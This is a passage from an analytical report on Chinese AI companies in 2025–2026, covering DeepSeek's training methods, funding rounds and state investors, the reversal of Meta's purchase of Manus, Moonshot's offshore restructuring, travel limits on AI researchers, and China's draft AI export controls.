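V3, released in December 2024, combined the new attention method with a "mixture of experts" design, in which a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and saves computation by sending each token to only a few of them. To stop a few experts from receiving most of the tokens, developers usually penalise uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided the penalty by adjusting how V3 chooses experts. It also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead.

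R1 followed in January 2025 and added reasoning. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the training program scores each one relative to the rest:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here r(i) is the reward for answer i, and A(i) determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A(i) is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Because each answer is compared with the group's average, DeepSeek did not need to train a second large model to estimate what reward to expect.

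V4, released as a preview in April 2026, mainly reduces the computation and memory needed to process very long texts. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words according to Fortune (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways of shortening the model's record of earlier text. One merges neighbouring entries and then uses only the most relevant of the merged entries. The other merges far more entries together but uses all the results. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the record.

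DeepSeek also changed the last stage of training. It trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all. V4 Pro's pre-training on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, roughly three times as much as V3's. The company estimated that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the best American models by three to six months, while CAISI found a gap of eight months across its tests.

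Most of these advances lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, as one would expect from a laboratory short of chips. Lower costs also suit its reliance on a single backer.

### The terms of the June round

Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication, attributes to Liang the principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". He dropped the rule against fundraising in the spring of 2026 to pay for computing capacity and improve employees' benefits, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. High-Flyer had been able to fund a 1 billion yuan supercomputer itself, but DeepSeek now wanted to raise 50 billion yuan.

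In April, early reports put DeepSeek's funding round at a minimum of $300 million and its valuation at $10 billion. By May 6, after the release of V4, the target had risen to as much as $7.35 billion and the valuation to between $45 billion and $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek eventually raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Accounts differ on whether the round closed in May or June, but a stock exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, an indirect investor, shows that investors had paid by June 17.

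Liang himself invested 20 billion yuan, about 40% of the total. Tencent invested 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital 3 billion each.

The terms were unusual. Most investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership holds the DeepSeek shares. These investors have no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Catenaa reports that in return they receive financial data and priority in later rounds. Many ordinary Chinese investment contracts would let them demand repayment before the five years are up.

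### Which state fund invested

In May, several outlets expected the state's chip fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead the round. The Next Web ran the headline *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, and China Daily reported that the fund was in talks to lead. As late as May 22, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) listed the fund as a lead investor alongside Alibaba and Tencent.

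Reports written after the round closed name a different investor, the national AI fund (Fan and Li, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026; The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, 2026). That fund contributed 1 billion yuan, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, so it did not lead the round either. The Big Fund may have dropped out of the talks, or people may have confused the two funds, since part of the AI fund's money came from the Big Fund. The later reports are more reliable on this point because they describe a completed deal.

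The national AI fund got better terms than any other investor. It invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up. But at the reported valuations, it bought only about 0.25% of the company, so it cannot outvote the founder, who has more than 80%.

A company raising 50 billion yuan hardly needed this 1 billion. According to The Next Web, state investors usually also bring access to state-linked customers and some regulatory protection, which were probably worth more to DeepSeek than the cash. Even a tiny direct stake gives the government a formal place among the shareholders, which Tencent did not get despite investing ten times as much.

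### What Liang reportedly told investors

Before the round closed, Liang met investors online for about four hours. In the unconfirmed minutes of that meeting, he blames DeepSeek's lag on a lack of computing power. A Chinese transcript began circulating in July, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated part of it. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript.

The leaked text is probably broadly genuine. Two months before the leak, TMTPost reported that Liang had told investors he would put open AGI research ahead of commercial products. His reported anger at the leak also makes more sense if the words were his. Individual sentences are less certain because the text was transcribed, lightly edited and translated.

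In the transcript, Liang describes continual learning as the main unsolved problem on the way to AGI. Today's models largely stop learning after training, while a person keeps learning at work. He admits nobody has found a method that works, but says DeepSeek has several promising ideas. He wants each new model to help DeepSeek's own researchers first, so they can build the next one sooner. He expects AI to need robot bodies eventually, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that he sees no need to work on them until AI can improve itself. The dangers of AGI apparently never came up.

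When Liang was asked whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, he replied that DeepSeek has to earn a living and "the government won't give me a single cent". He hoped for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026 and thought the company was not far from a profit. He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could survive by selling access to its existing models.

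DeepSeek's founder also expected to keep releasing its best models openly, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone run the models for free, so the company earns money from customers who prefer to use its servers. Cheap models therefore matter to its business as well as its research. DeepSeek cared much less about its consumer products and considered closing them in 2025.

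ChinaTalk reports that required tasks are supposed to take up no more than half of DeepSeek employees' time. They can spend the rest on their own projects if there is enough computing power, and they rarely work overtime. Liang argued that exploratory work needs ideas more than chips. But he also said that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing examples for models to learn from. If so, researchers may have less freedom in practice than the limit on required tasks suggests.

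His remarks about data are also relevant to the drawbacks of relying on a single backer. In one answer, he said that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelling as its American competitors. In another, he said that money had little to do with it and that Chinese companies had simply started late, only about half a year earlier. Both could be true if DeepSeek put off labelling while it was short of money and then could not make up the lost time with new funds. In that case, independence from investors delayed DeepSeek's labelling work while protecting other parts of its research.

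### The pause and the October round

DeepSeek began talks on a second round within weeks of closing the first. It wanted at least 10 billion yuan more, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. In late July, days after the transcript spread online, it told some prospective investors, who had expected to sign within days, that it was suspending the deal. Fan and Li, citing people familiar with the matter, attribute the decision partly to Liang's frustration at seeing his remarks to investors online.

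Few Chinese founders could afford to turn away willing investors. DeepSeek kept releasing models, including a new version of V4 Pro in August and V4.1 Flash in September.

The talks resumed and ended in October with a far larger sum. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that the company raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion before settling on about 100 billion. This round alone exceeded total investment in Chinese AI companies in a typical recent year. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the final total at about 105.5 billion yuan and identifies the investors from company registry records.

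| | June round | October round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | Over 50 billion yuan | About 100–105 billion yuan |
| Value of company after the round | About 350–420 billion yuan | About 615 billion yuan |
| Liang's own contribution | 20 billion yuan | Not disclosed |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| CATL | 5 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| Known state-backed investors | National AI fund | China Mobile, China Telecom, a Citic Securities entity |
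| Liang's stake afterwards | 81.65% | 67.4% |

China Mobile and the Citic Securities entity each supplied about 7.7% of the October money, or roughly 8 billion yuan. China Telecom supplied less than the fifth-largest investor, which supplied 7.2%. These three state-backed investors therefore provided between 15% and 23% of the round, which gave them between 2.7% and 4% of DeepSeek. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* also describes some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

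The true share of state money is probably higher, because several private venture firms also invested and some of their money probably came from the state. Governments in distant cities may therefore have helped fund DeepSeek without having any say in it.

The drop in Liang's stake almost exactly matches the dilution from the new shares, so he seems to have sold few or none of his own. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms of the October round. It raised the money through a new partnership that holds 17.3% of the company, an arrangement at least similar to the one in June.

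### What one company can prove

DeepSeek shows that a private company in China can pursue AGI for three years without product targets or outside investors. Neither the filing system nor the content rules prevented this, and no official had to select the company first. Liang carried the financial risk himself and could wait for results.

It is harder to show that this freedom produced better models. Moonshot raised money from ordinary investors, and its Kimi K3 came closer to the American frontier in July 2026 than DeepSeek's V4 Pro had in April, so patient investors are evidently not necessary for building a strong model. But the comparison is not entirely fair to DeepSeek, because other companies use the methods it publishes. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 had much the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3. Companies with impatient investors can spend less on basic research if they can use DeepSeek's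 results.

DeepSeek also benefited from its early stock of chips, and people in the industry describe Liang as unusually good at both engineering and research. An equally patient investor without chips might have achieved far less.

A founder's money does not always produce a laboratory. Wang Huiwen, a wealthy co-founder of Meituan, started a model company called Lightyear in 2023, and Meituan soon absorbed it. According to Liang, Wang bore all the losses himself to spare the other investors.

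DeepSeek's case doesn't show how many other companies never got started. Investors' doubts in 2023 did not stop DeepSeek, because Liang owned a hedge fund. A researcher with the same plan and no fortune would probably have given up or joined Alibaba, and would not appear in any database of AI companies. Counting such people would require records of the proposals that venture firms and state funds turned down. A comparison with the United States would require a similar count there, because American investors also reject good ideas.

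The new rounds are weak evidence that Chinese investors have become more patient, because investors accepted the five-year lock-up when DeepSeek was already world-famous and had a finished frontier model. The same terms would have been a better test of their patience in 2023, when DeepSeek had only chips and a plan.

Even DeepSeek eventually needed outside money. A hedge fund's trading profits could support models such as V3, but competing at the frontier in 2026 took far more than one fund could comfortably provide. A rich founder can apparently replace venture investors early on, when the risk is greatest and the sums are smaller, but not indefinitely.

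### State shareholders and the Shanghai listing

DeepSeek's published research has not visibly changed direction since June. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) continued the fundamental work on efficiency that DeepSeek did before it had outside shareholders. It introduced another new architecture, which also handles images. Most of a user's prompt skips part of the network, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating a response. Layers also share their records of earlier text, which saves more memory.

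The paper is only modest evidence, because the team had probably chosen much of the design before the money arrived. The October investors have had even less time to influence anything. State money has not stopped this line of research so far, but it is too early to say that it never will.

The state also influenced DeepSeek before it owned any shares. Liang attended a government policy symposium in January 2025, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity. Officials reportedly encouraged the company to train on Huawei chips later that year, and some of its staff reportedly gave up their passports. Simply comparing DeepSeek's research before and after June 2026 would therefore miss much of this influence.

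China Mobile and China Telecom both sell computing services, and cheap, capable models could bring them customers. They may want DeepSeek to spend more time adapting models to their needs and could press for it, but their small stakes give them little power to insist. Liang could also decide that their business is worth the engineers' time, which would change the research without a shareholder vote.

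A stock market listing could matter more. DeepSeek has begun preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology companies. In July it aimed to file by the end of 2026, but ChinaTalk reports that Liang pushed the plans back after the leak. In November, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) described a possible listing in 2027.

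Public investors would be buying shares in a company worth well over a hundred times the revenue that Liang hoped for in 2026, so they would expect sales to grow quickly. A falling share price would make it harder to raise money or reward staff with shares. Liang told investors that serious research leads to better business in the long run, but public shareholders can sell at any time and may not wait that long.

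The listing would also weaken his control somewhat. His 67.4% stake is just above the two thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires for major decisions, such as changing the articles of association. If new shares made up a tenth of the company after the listing, his stake would fall to about 61%. He would still win ordinary votes, and he could keep a larger majority through the partnership he manages or shares with extra votes. DeepSeek would also have to disclose its research spending and customer revenue in the prospectus, and later annual reports would show whether the balance between them shifts.

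## Manus and Moonshot: limits on foreign owners, money and travel

During 2026 the Chinese government tightened its control over who may buy or fund the country's AI companies and which of their staff may travel abroad. Its clearest intervention was a public order to reverse the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent that Chinese engineers had developed. Reports that officials also restricted American investment in Moonshot and foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff rely on unnamed sources.

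### The sale and return of Manus

Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, built the early version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company with nearly the same name operated the product, which came out in March 2025. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and took a board seat. A few months later Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

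Meta announced its purchase of Manus on December 29, 2025. Neither company disclosed the price, but press reports put it at $2 billion to $3 billion. On January 8, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. In March, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The newspaper described this as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and the ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

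The NDRC announced on April 27 that it was prohibiting the foreign acquisition and requiring the parties to withdraw from it. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The Manus Decision* (2026), calls the prohibition the first publicly confirmed use of China's security review of foreign investment to undo a cross-border AI deal.

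Undoing the deal took months because Meta had already begun to absorb the company. In June, early investors HSG (also called HongShan), ZhenFund and Tencent were reportedly planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture registered in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). If they paid that price, they gave up roughly what Meta had reportedly paid and again held shares instead of cash.

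Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026) reported that Manus formally became independent on September 1, with its founders still in charge. Five weeks later, its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) reported that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and that the three early investors joined. Benchmark was not among the investors named.

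### How China could stop an American company buying a Singaporean one

Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". Under measures in force since January 2021, a foreign investor must file for a security review before taking control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Control can mean owning more than half the shares or having enough influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), by a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, describes three stages of review lasting up to 15, 30 and 60 business days. Officials can extend the last stage. They can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, they must restore the situation that existed before it.

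The NDRC's decision referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in any company. Chambers infers that officials treated the technology, the team and the move to Singapore as one continuous undertaking that had begun in China. On this reading, the new place of registration made no difference. This is plausible, but the NDRC gave no reasons. Zhou also relies on inference, suggesting that the NDRC was concerned about losing technology, data and engineers to a leading American competitor and about an apparent attempt to escape Chinese regulation.

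The security review is the only power the government is confirmed to have used. The commerce ministry had mentioned export controls, but the list of controlled technologies covered certain AI interfaces only if developers had designed them specifically for Chinese or minority languages. It is unclear whether anything in Manus met that description. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the export rules the ministry proposed in October 2026 would close this gap by requiring a licence for similar changes of ownership.

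Meta could not appeal, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final. The United States also cited national security when it forced ByteDance to reduce its stake in TikTok's American business to below 20%, but Congress published its reasons and the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the law. Founders and investors can learn from those records what the government objects to, but they cannot tell from the Manus decision how many Chinese engineers or how much early work in Beijing would bring a company under review.

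### American money needs two governments' consent

Three days before the Manus decision, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) presents this as part of the response to the Manus sale. Moonshot and StepFun reportedly received the guidance. Regulators had also "decided on" similar restrictions for ByteDance, according to Reuters, which corrected an earlier summary saying they had "told" the company about them.

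No agency has published the instruction, so its scope is uncertain. A venture fund can have limited partners in several countries, and it is unclear whether officials would count a Hong Kong fund with some American money as American.

The United States had already restricted the same investments in January 2025, when President Biden's limits took effect. Lazarus describes the American rule as a ban on backing Chinese AI and chip companies and concludes that both countries are closing off these investments at the same time. The rule is somewhat narrower, since it covers only some AI systems. Benchmark also invested in Manus several months after the rule took effect, before Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore.

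Beijing's instruction therefore matters most for deals that Washington still allows. Its separate effect is hard to measure, because an American fund that stays out of Moonshot's next round could be responding to either government, or could have already stopped investing in China, as other dollar investors did.

State investors are one likely replacement for foreign investors. Lazarus cites PitchBook figures showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025.

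### What an offshore holding company does

Moonshot raised most of its money through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Typically, the founders register such a company, foreign funds buy its shares in dollars, and it controls the business in China. Where the law allows foreign ownership, the holding company owns the Chinese company. In restricted fields such as internet services, it controls the Chinese company through contracts, while someone else, usually the founders, legally owns it. Lawyers call the contractual version a variable interest entity (VIE) and use "red-chip structure" more broadly for arrangements with an offshore parent.

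The web portal Sina pioneered the contractual version for its American listing in 2000, and Alibaba and Tencent later used it (Caixin, *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures*, 2026). This version let dollar funds sell their shares on foreign exchanges and made it easier to give founders extra votes and to give employees shares.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, owns about 79% of its Chinese company on paper. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan and others put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands. If Moonshot closed that company without giving these investors something in return, they would lose their claim on the business. They therefore have to exchange their old shares for new ones in China and renegotiate their rights to sell or redeem shares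 or buy more.

The exchange can also be expensive. Suppose a fund paid $100 million for offshore shares that are now worth $500 million. Moonshot buys the shares back, and the fund puts the proceeds into the Chinese company. The fund would owe $40 million if China's 10% tax on indirect transfers applied to its gain, even though it has not cashed out. Moonshot also needs enough cash or a short-term loan to pay the fund before the fund reinvests the money.

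Yang may also face more personal risk, because founders are more often liable under redemption clauses when investors buy into a Chinese company directly. Moonshot has not disclosed its new terms, and Yang could probably refuse such a clause because so many investors are willing to fund the company.

### Moonshot's restructuring and its rising price

China's securities regulator said in March 2026 that it had told some companies to dismantle their offshore parents before listing in Hong Kong. MiniMax had listed with a Cayman parent as recently as January. The regulator denied that it had banned contractual structures, but only 28 of the 470 overseas listings it had accepted by mid-April under rules introduced in 2023 used them. Approval took about 475 days for these companies, compared with 252 or fewer for others.

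The regulator says it is concerned that such structures are opaque. Caixin reports that officials also worry about companies getting around limits on foreign ownership and keeping profits offshore while their data remains in China. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes the preferred alternative, in which the Chinese company itself lists in Hong Kong.

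StepFun changed first, converting its Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on April 3. The decision was easier because StepFun has many state shareholders, which would otherwise need approval to hold assets offshore. Reuters' sources gave a similar explanation in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026).

Moonshot was more reluctant. It first sought an exemption, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. In May it emailed shareholders that it would begin dismantling the structure (Bloomberg Law, *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO*, 2026). One plan was to turn the Chinese company into a joint venture so that dollar funds could remain shareholders (CnTechPost, *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO*, 2026). By August it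 was considering having foreign investors either set up investment companies inside China or sell their old stakes and return through new Chinese entities, according to *ИИ-стартап Moonshot AI отложил выход на биржу из-за требований Пекина* (Многословный, 2026, relaying a Financial Times report).

Most of these details, like most of the valuations below, come from unnamed sources. But company records confirm that Moonshot's Chinese company became a joint-stock company on July 29, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* (2026).

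| Date | Reported valuation | Restructuring and listing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $4.3 billion | Offshore parent in place |
| Early 2026 | $10 billion | Company begins to consider Hong Kong |
| April 2026 | $18 billion (sought) | Still deciding whether to keep the offshore parent |
| May 2026 | About $20 billion | Tells shareholders it will dismantle the structure |
| July 2026 | Over $30 billion (expected) | Seeks shareholders' approval to list |
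| September 2026 | No new figure | Reportedly files for a listing in confidence |
| October 2026 | About $50 billion | Closes its last private round |
| November 2026 | No new figure | Restructuring nearly complete |

Moonshot's reported value rose more than elevenfold in ten months, while Beijing was restricting its sources of money. It raised about $3.9 billion between November 2025 and May 2026. The listing may have slipped a little. In July the company told investors it could list in as little as six months, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). After the September filing, which The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, the listing was expected in early 2027. Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile for investors, gives the first quarter.

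The wait may even have helped Moonshot. Its annual recurring revenue grew from $300 million in June to $1 billion in August, after it released Kimi K3. The listing could raise up to $5 billion, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* (2026). New shares worth $5 billion would equal 10% of the company's existing value at a $50 billion valuation, compared with about 17% at $30 billion. Some investors reportedly fear that the market will fall before Moonshot can list, which would erase this advantage.

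### Permission to travel and to share expertise

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). According to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*, officials choose founders, researchers and executives for these restrictions based on their strategic value, regardless of rank or employer.

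*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that China has long held the passports of some academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies. Applying such limits to private AI laboratories is new, although some DeepSeek employees had reportedly given up their passports earlier. The government has not published a list or any criteria, and nobody outside it knows how many requests officials refuse. The requirement is mainly a nuisance if they approve most trips quickly, but it could isolate some of the country's best researchers if they refuse visits to American laboratories or conferences.

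The rules on overseas investment are better documented because the government published them in early June. They allow security reviews of Chinese investments and transfers abroad that could affect national interests. They also cover services such as sending technical experts abroad or training people there, according to The Times of India's *China tightens curbs on foreign investments*. A company may not use training or foreign postings to pass on restricted technology. A Chinese laboratory opening a research office in Singapore might therefore need approval for what its engineers teach their new colleagues, as well as for the money it invests.

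Analysts disagree about whom the rules will affect and how much. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thinks the main targets are Chinese companies and investors. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects Europe to have more trouble accessing Chinese AI expertise. James Zimmerman, who chairs the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it was too early to predict a major change in companies' relationships with Chinese partners.

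According to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials have also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad broke export control laws. The sources also said officials had discussed new limits on who may fund such companies, though these were only an idea in July.

### Effects on research

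The Manus order removed one way for investors to cash out, a sale to an American company. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a tenth of a start-up. It expects a 5% chance of a listing at $2 billion and a 10% chance that an American company will pay $500 million. On average, the fund's share would bring in $10 million from a listing and $5 million from a sale. Without an American buyer, the fund can expect only to get its money back, with no reward for the risk. A Chinese company might buy the start-up instead, but perhaps for less.

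This loss would probably matter most to investors in young companies, which are unlikely to list on a stock exchange soon. Manus and Moonshot both raised large sums after the intervention, so the restrictions have not cut off funding for successful companies. There are no figures yet on whether fewer new laboratories have found investors since April.

Research at Moonshot did not visibly slow either. The company released Kimi K3 in July, about two months after it told shareholders about the restructuring. The restructuring mainly occupies lawyers and bankers and takes no chips away from researchers. Despite the limits on American shareholders, Moonshot still works with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

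Travel limits would take longer to have an effect. K3 came out seven weeks after Bloomberg's report, so its developers must have done most of the work before the report. Chinese laboratories can still read foreign papers and publish their own, but they could miss informal advice about failed experiments, which researchers seldom write up. They could also lose job candidates. A Chinese researcher in California may hesitate to join DeepSeek if they might then need permission to visit former colleagues. No study has measured either effect.

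The restrictions could also encourage people to leave sooner. Manus moved after its engineers had built the product in China, and the NDRC could cite that history. A founder who wants to sell to an American company now has a reason to start abroad, before there is any Chinese business to review. A promising researcher has a reason to leave before becoming important enough to need permission. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the travel limits could backfire this way. There are no counts of such departures. Measuring them would require comparing where Chinese AI graduates started companies or took jobs before and after the spring of 2026.

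The expected benefit for China is that skilled people and technology stay in the country. Chambers argues that if American companies could freely buy China's most promising start-ups, they would take over its best work or eliminate future competitors. The Manus case only partly shows that an order can prevent this. Meta lost the company and the founders kept control, but Manus had already moved its core team to Singapore, and the order did not by itself bring those engineers back to China. Meta's staff also kept what they had learned during the months the two companies worked together.

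## The October 2026 proposal to control AI exports

The Manus order undid a completed sale. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed rules that would require permission beforehand and apply to models as well as companies. Their Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

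### A draft list and a duty already in force

The list of technologies is only a draft. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that would need a licence. The banned group, according to the firm's summary, includes tools that write and disguise malicious code, AI agents for defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", the category that China protects most strictly. The licensed group includes the core technology of large models, some AI agents and some AI chip designs, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It also includes technology for running more than 10,000 AI chips as one cluster.

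The public could comment until November 15. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on December 3, still describes the list as a proposal, so the ministries had apparently not adopted it by then.

A duty to register exports, however, took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting anything on the draft list, a company must tell the commerce ministry the technology's recipient, destination country, intended use and approximate price, as 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses a technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports that had begun before October 16 but were not complete. The ministry can add other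 cases later.

Registration gives the ministry information but is not a licence. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement, and suggests that the ministry wants better data before deciding what to license.

In a set of questions and answers that 宜欣 reproduced, the ministry said that before publishing the draft it had asked research institutes and industry bodies to assess the plan and had listened to major companies. It did not say what the companies had asked for. The October draft is narrower than the pre-release review that officials were reportedly discussing in July, because it would not delay a launch inside China.

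### Three tests for a large model

The draft defines a large model's core technology broadly. It includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the model's architecture and methods for making training or use more efficient. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP
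- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use, safety or efficiency

The compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and California's frontier-model law, SB 53. No Chinese model released by October 20 is thought to have reached it. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

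The difference comes from "mixture of experts" designs. As its name indicates, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. By the usual rule of thumb, training would take:

6 × (95 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Alibaba would have to train its 2.4-trillion-parameter model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A model of the same size that used all of them would pass the threshold with about 7 trillion tokens. A compute test alone would therefore miss the large, sparse models that Chinese laboratories build because they are short of chips.

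| Model | Total parameters | Reaches 10^26 FLOP? | What would bring it under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | No | Size |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | No | Size |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | No | A top-ten place |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Under 2 trillion | No | A top-ten place |

The top-ten test could cover almost any successful Chinese model. ChinaTalk points out that the draft does not specify whose rankings count, and that a place on one narrow measure might be enough. DeepSeek's models could qualify on training efficiency, the company's speciality. Meituan has no model above 2 trillion parameters, but its model that is popular on the OpenRouter marketplace could qualify on usage.

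According to Akin, the relevant ranking is the one at the time of export. A company could therefore need a licence one month and not the next because American rivals had released better models. The draft would still cover Kimi K3 because of its size, but it could soon stop covering a smaller model that fell in the rankings as quickly as K3 did.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat this entry as independent of the size threshold, so a 2-trillion-parameter model would need a licence whatever its training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead describes the draft as if a model had to meet both conditions. The data entry has exceptions, for example when important data makes up no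 more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer takes certain precautions. A model exempted this way can still fall under the other tests.

### What counts as an export

The ministry mainly asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a Chinese chatbot receives answers but not the model, so the ministry does not treat this as exporting the model. Sending the weights to a server in Singapore is an export, even if the Chinese company owns the server and keeps all the rights.

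The table shows how the ministry would treat a model that meets one of the three tests.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on a phone or computer | Not an export of the model |
| New release of open weights | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
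| Weights handed privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| Weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |

Some of these categories overlap. A company might serve foreign customers through a programming interface but run the model in a rented data centre in Malaysia for faster responses. Moving the weights to Malaysia would be an export, even though the customers' use would not. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also warn that the ministry has not defined "lightweight", so a company cannot rely on calling its product an on-device model.

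Anyone may keep using the open weights that Moonshot or DeepSeek has already published, but a new model above the thresholds would need a licence. The ministry says companies could generally export as soon as they had filed. The exemption for public technology does not cover anything a developer has kept private, so Moonshot could not rely on it to send a foreign partner Kimi K3's unpublished training code, even though the weights are online.

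### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

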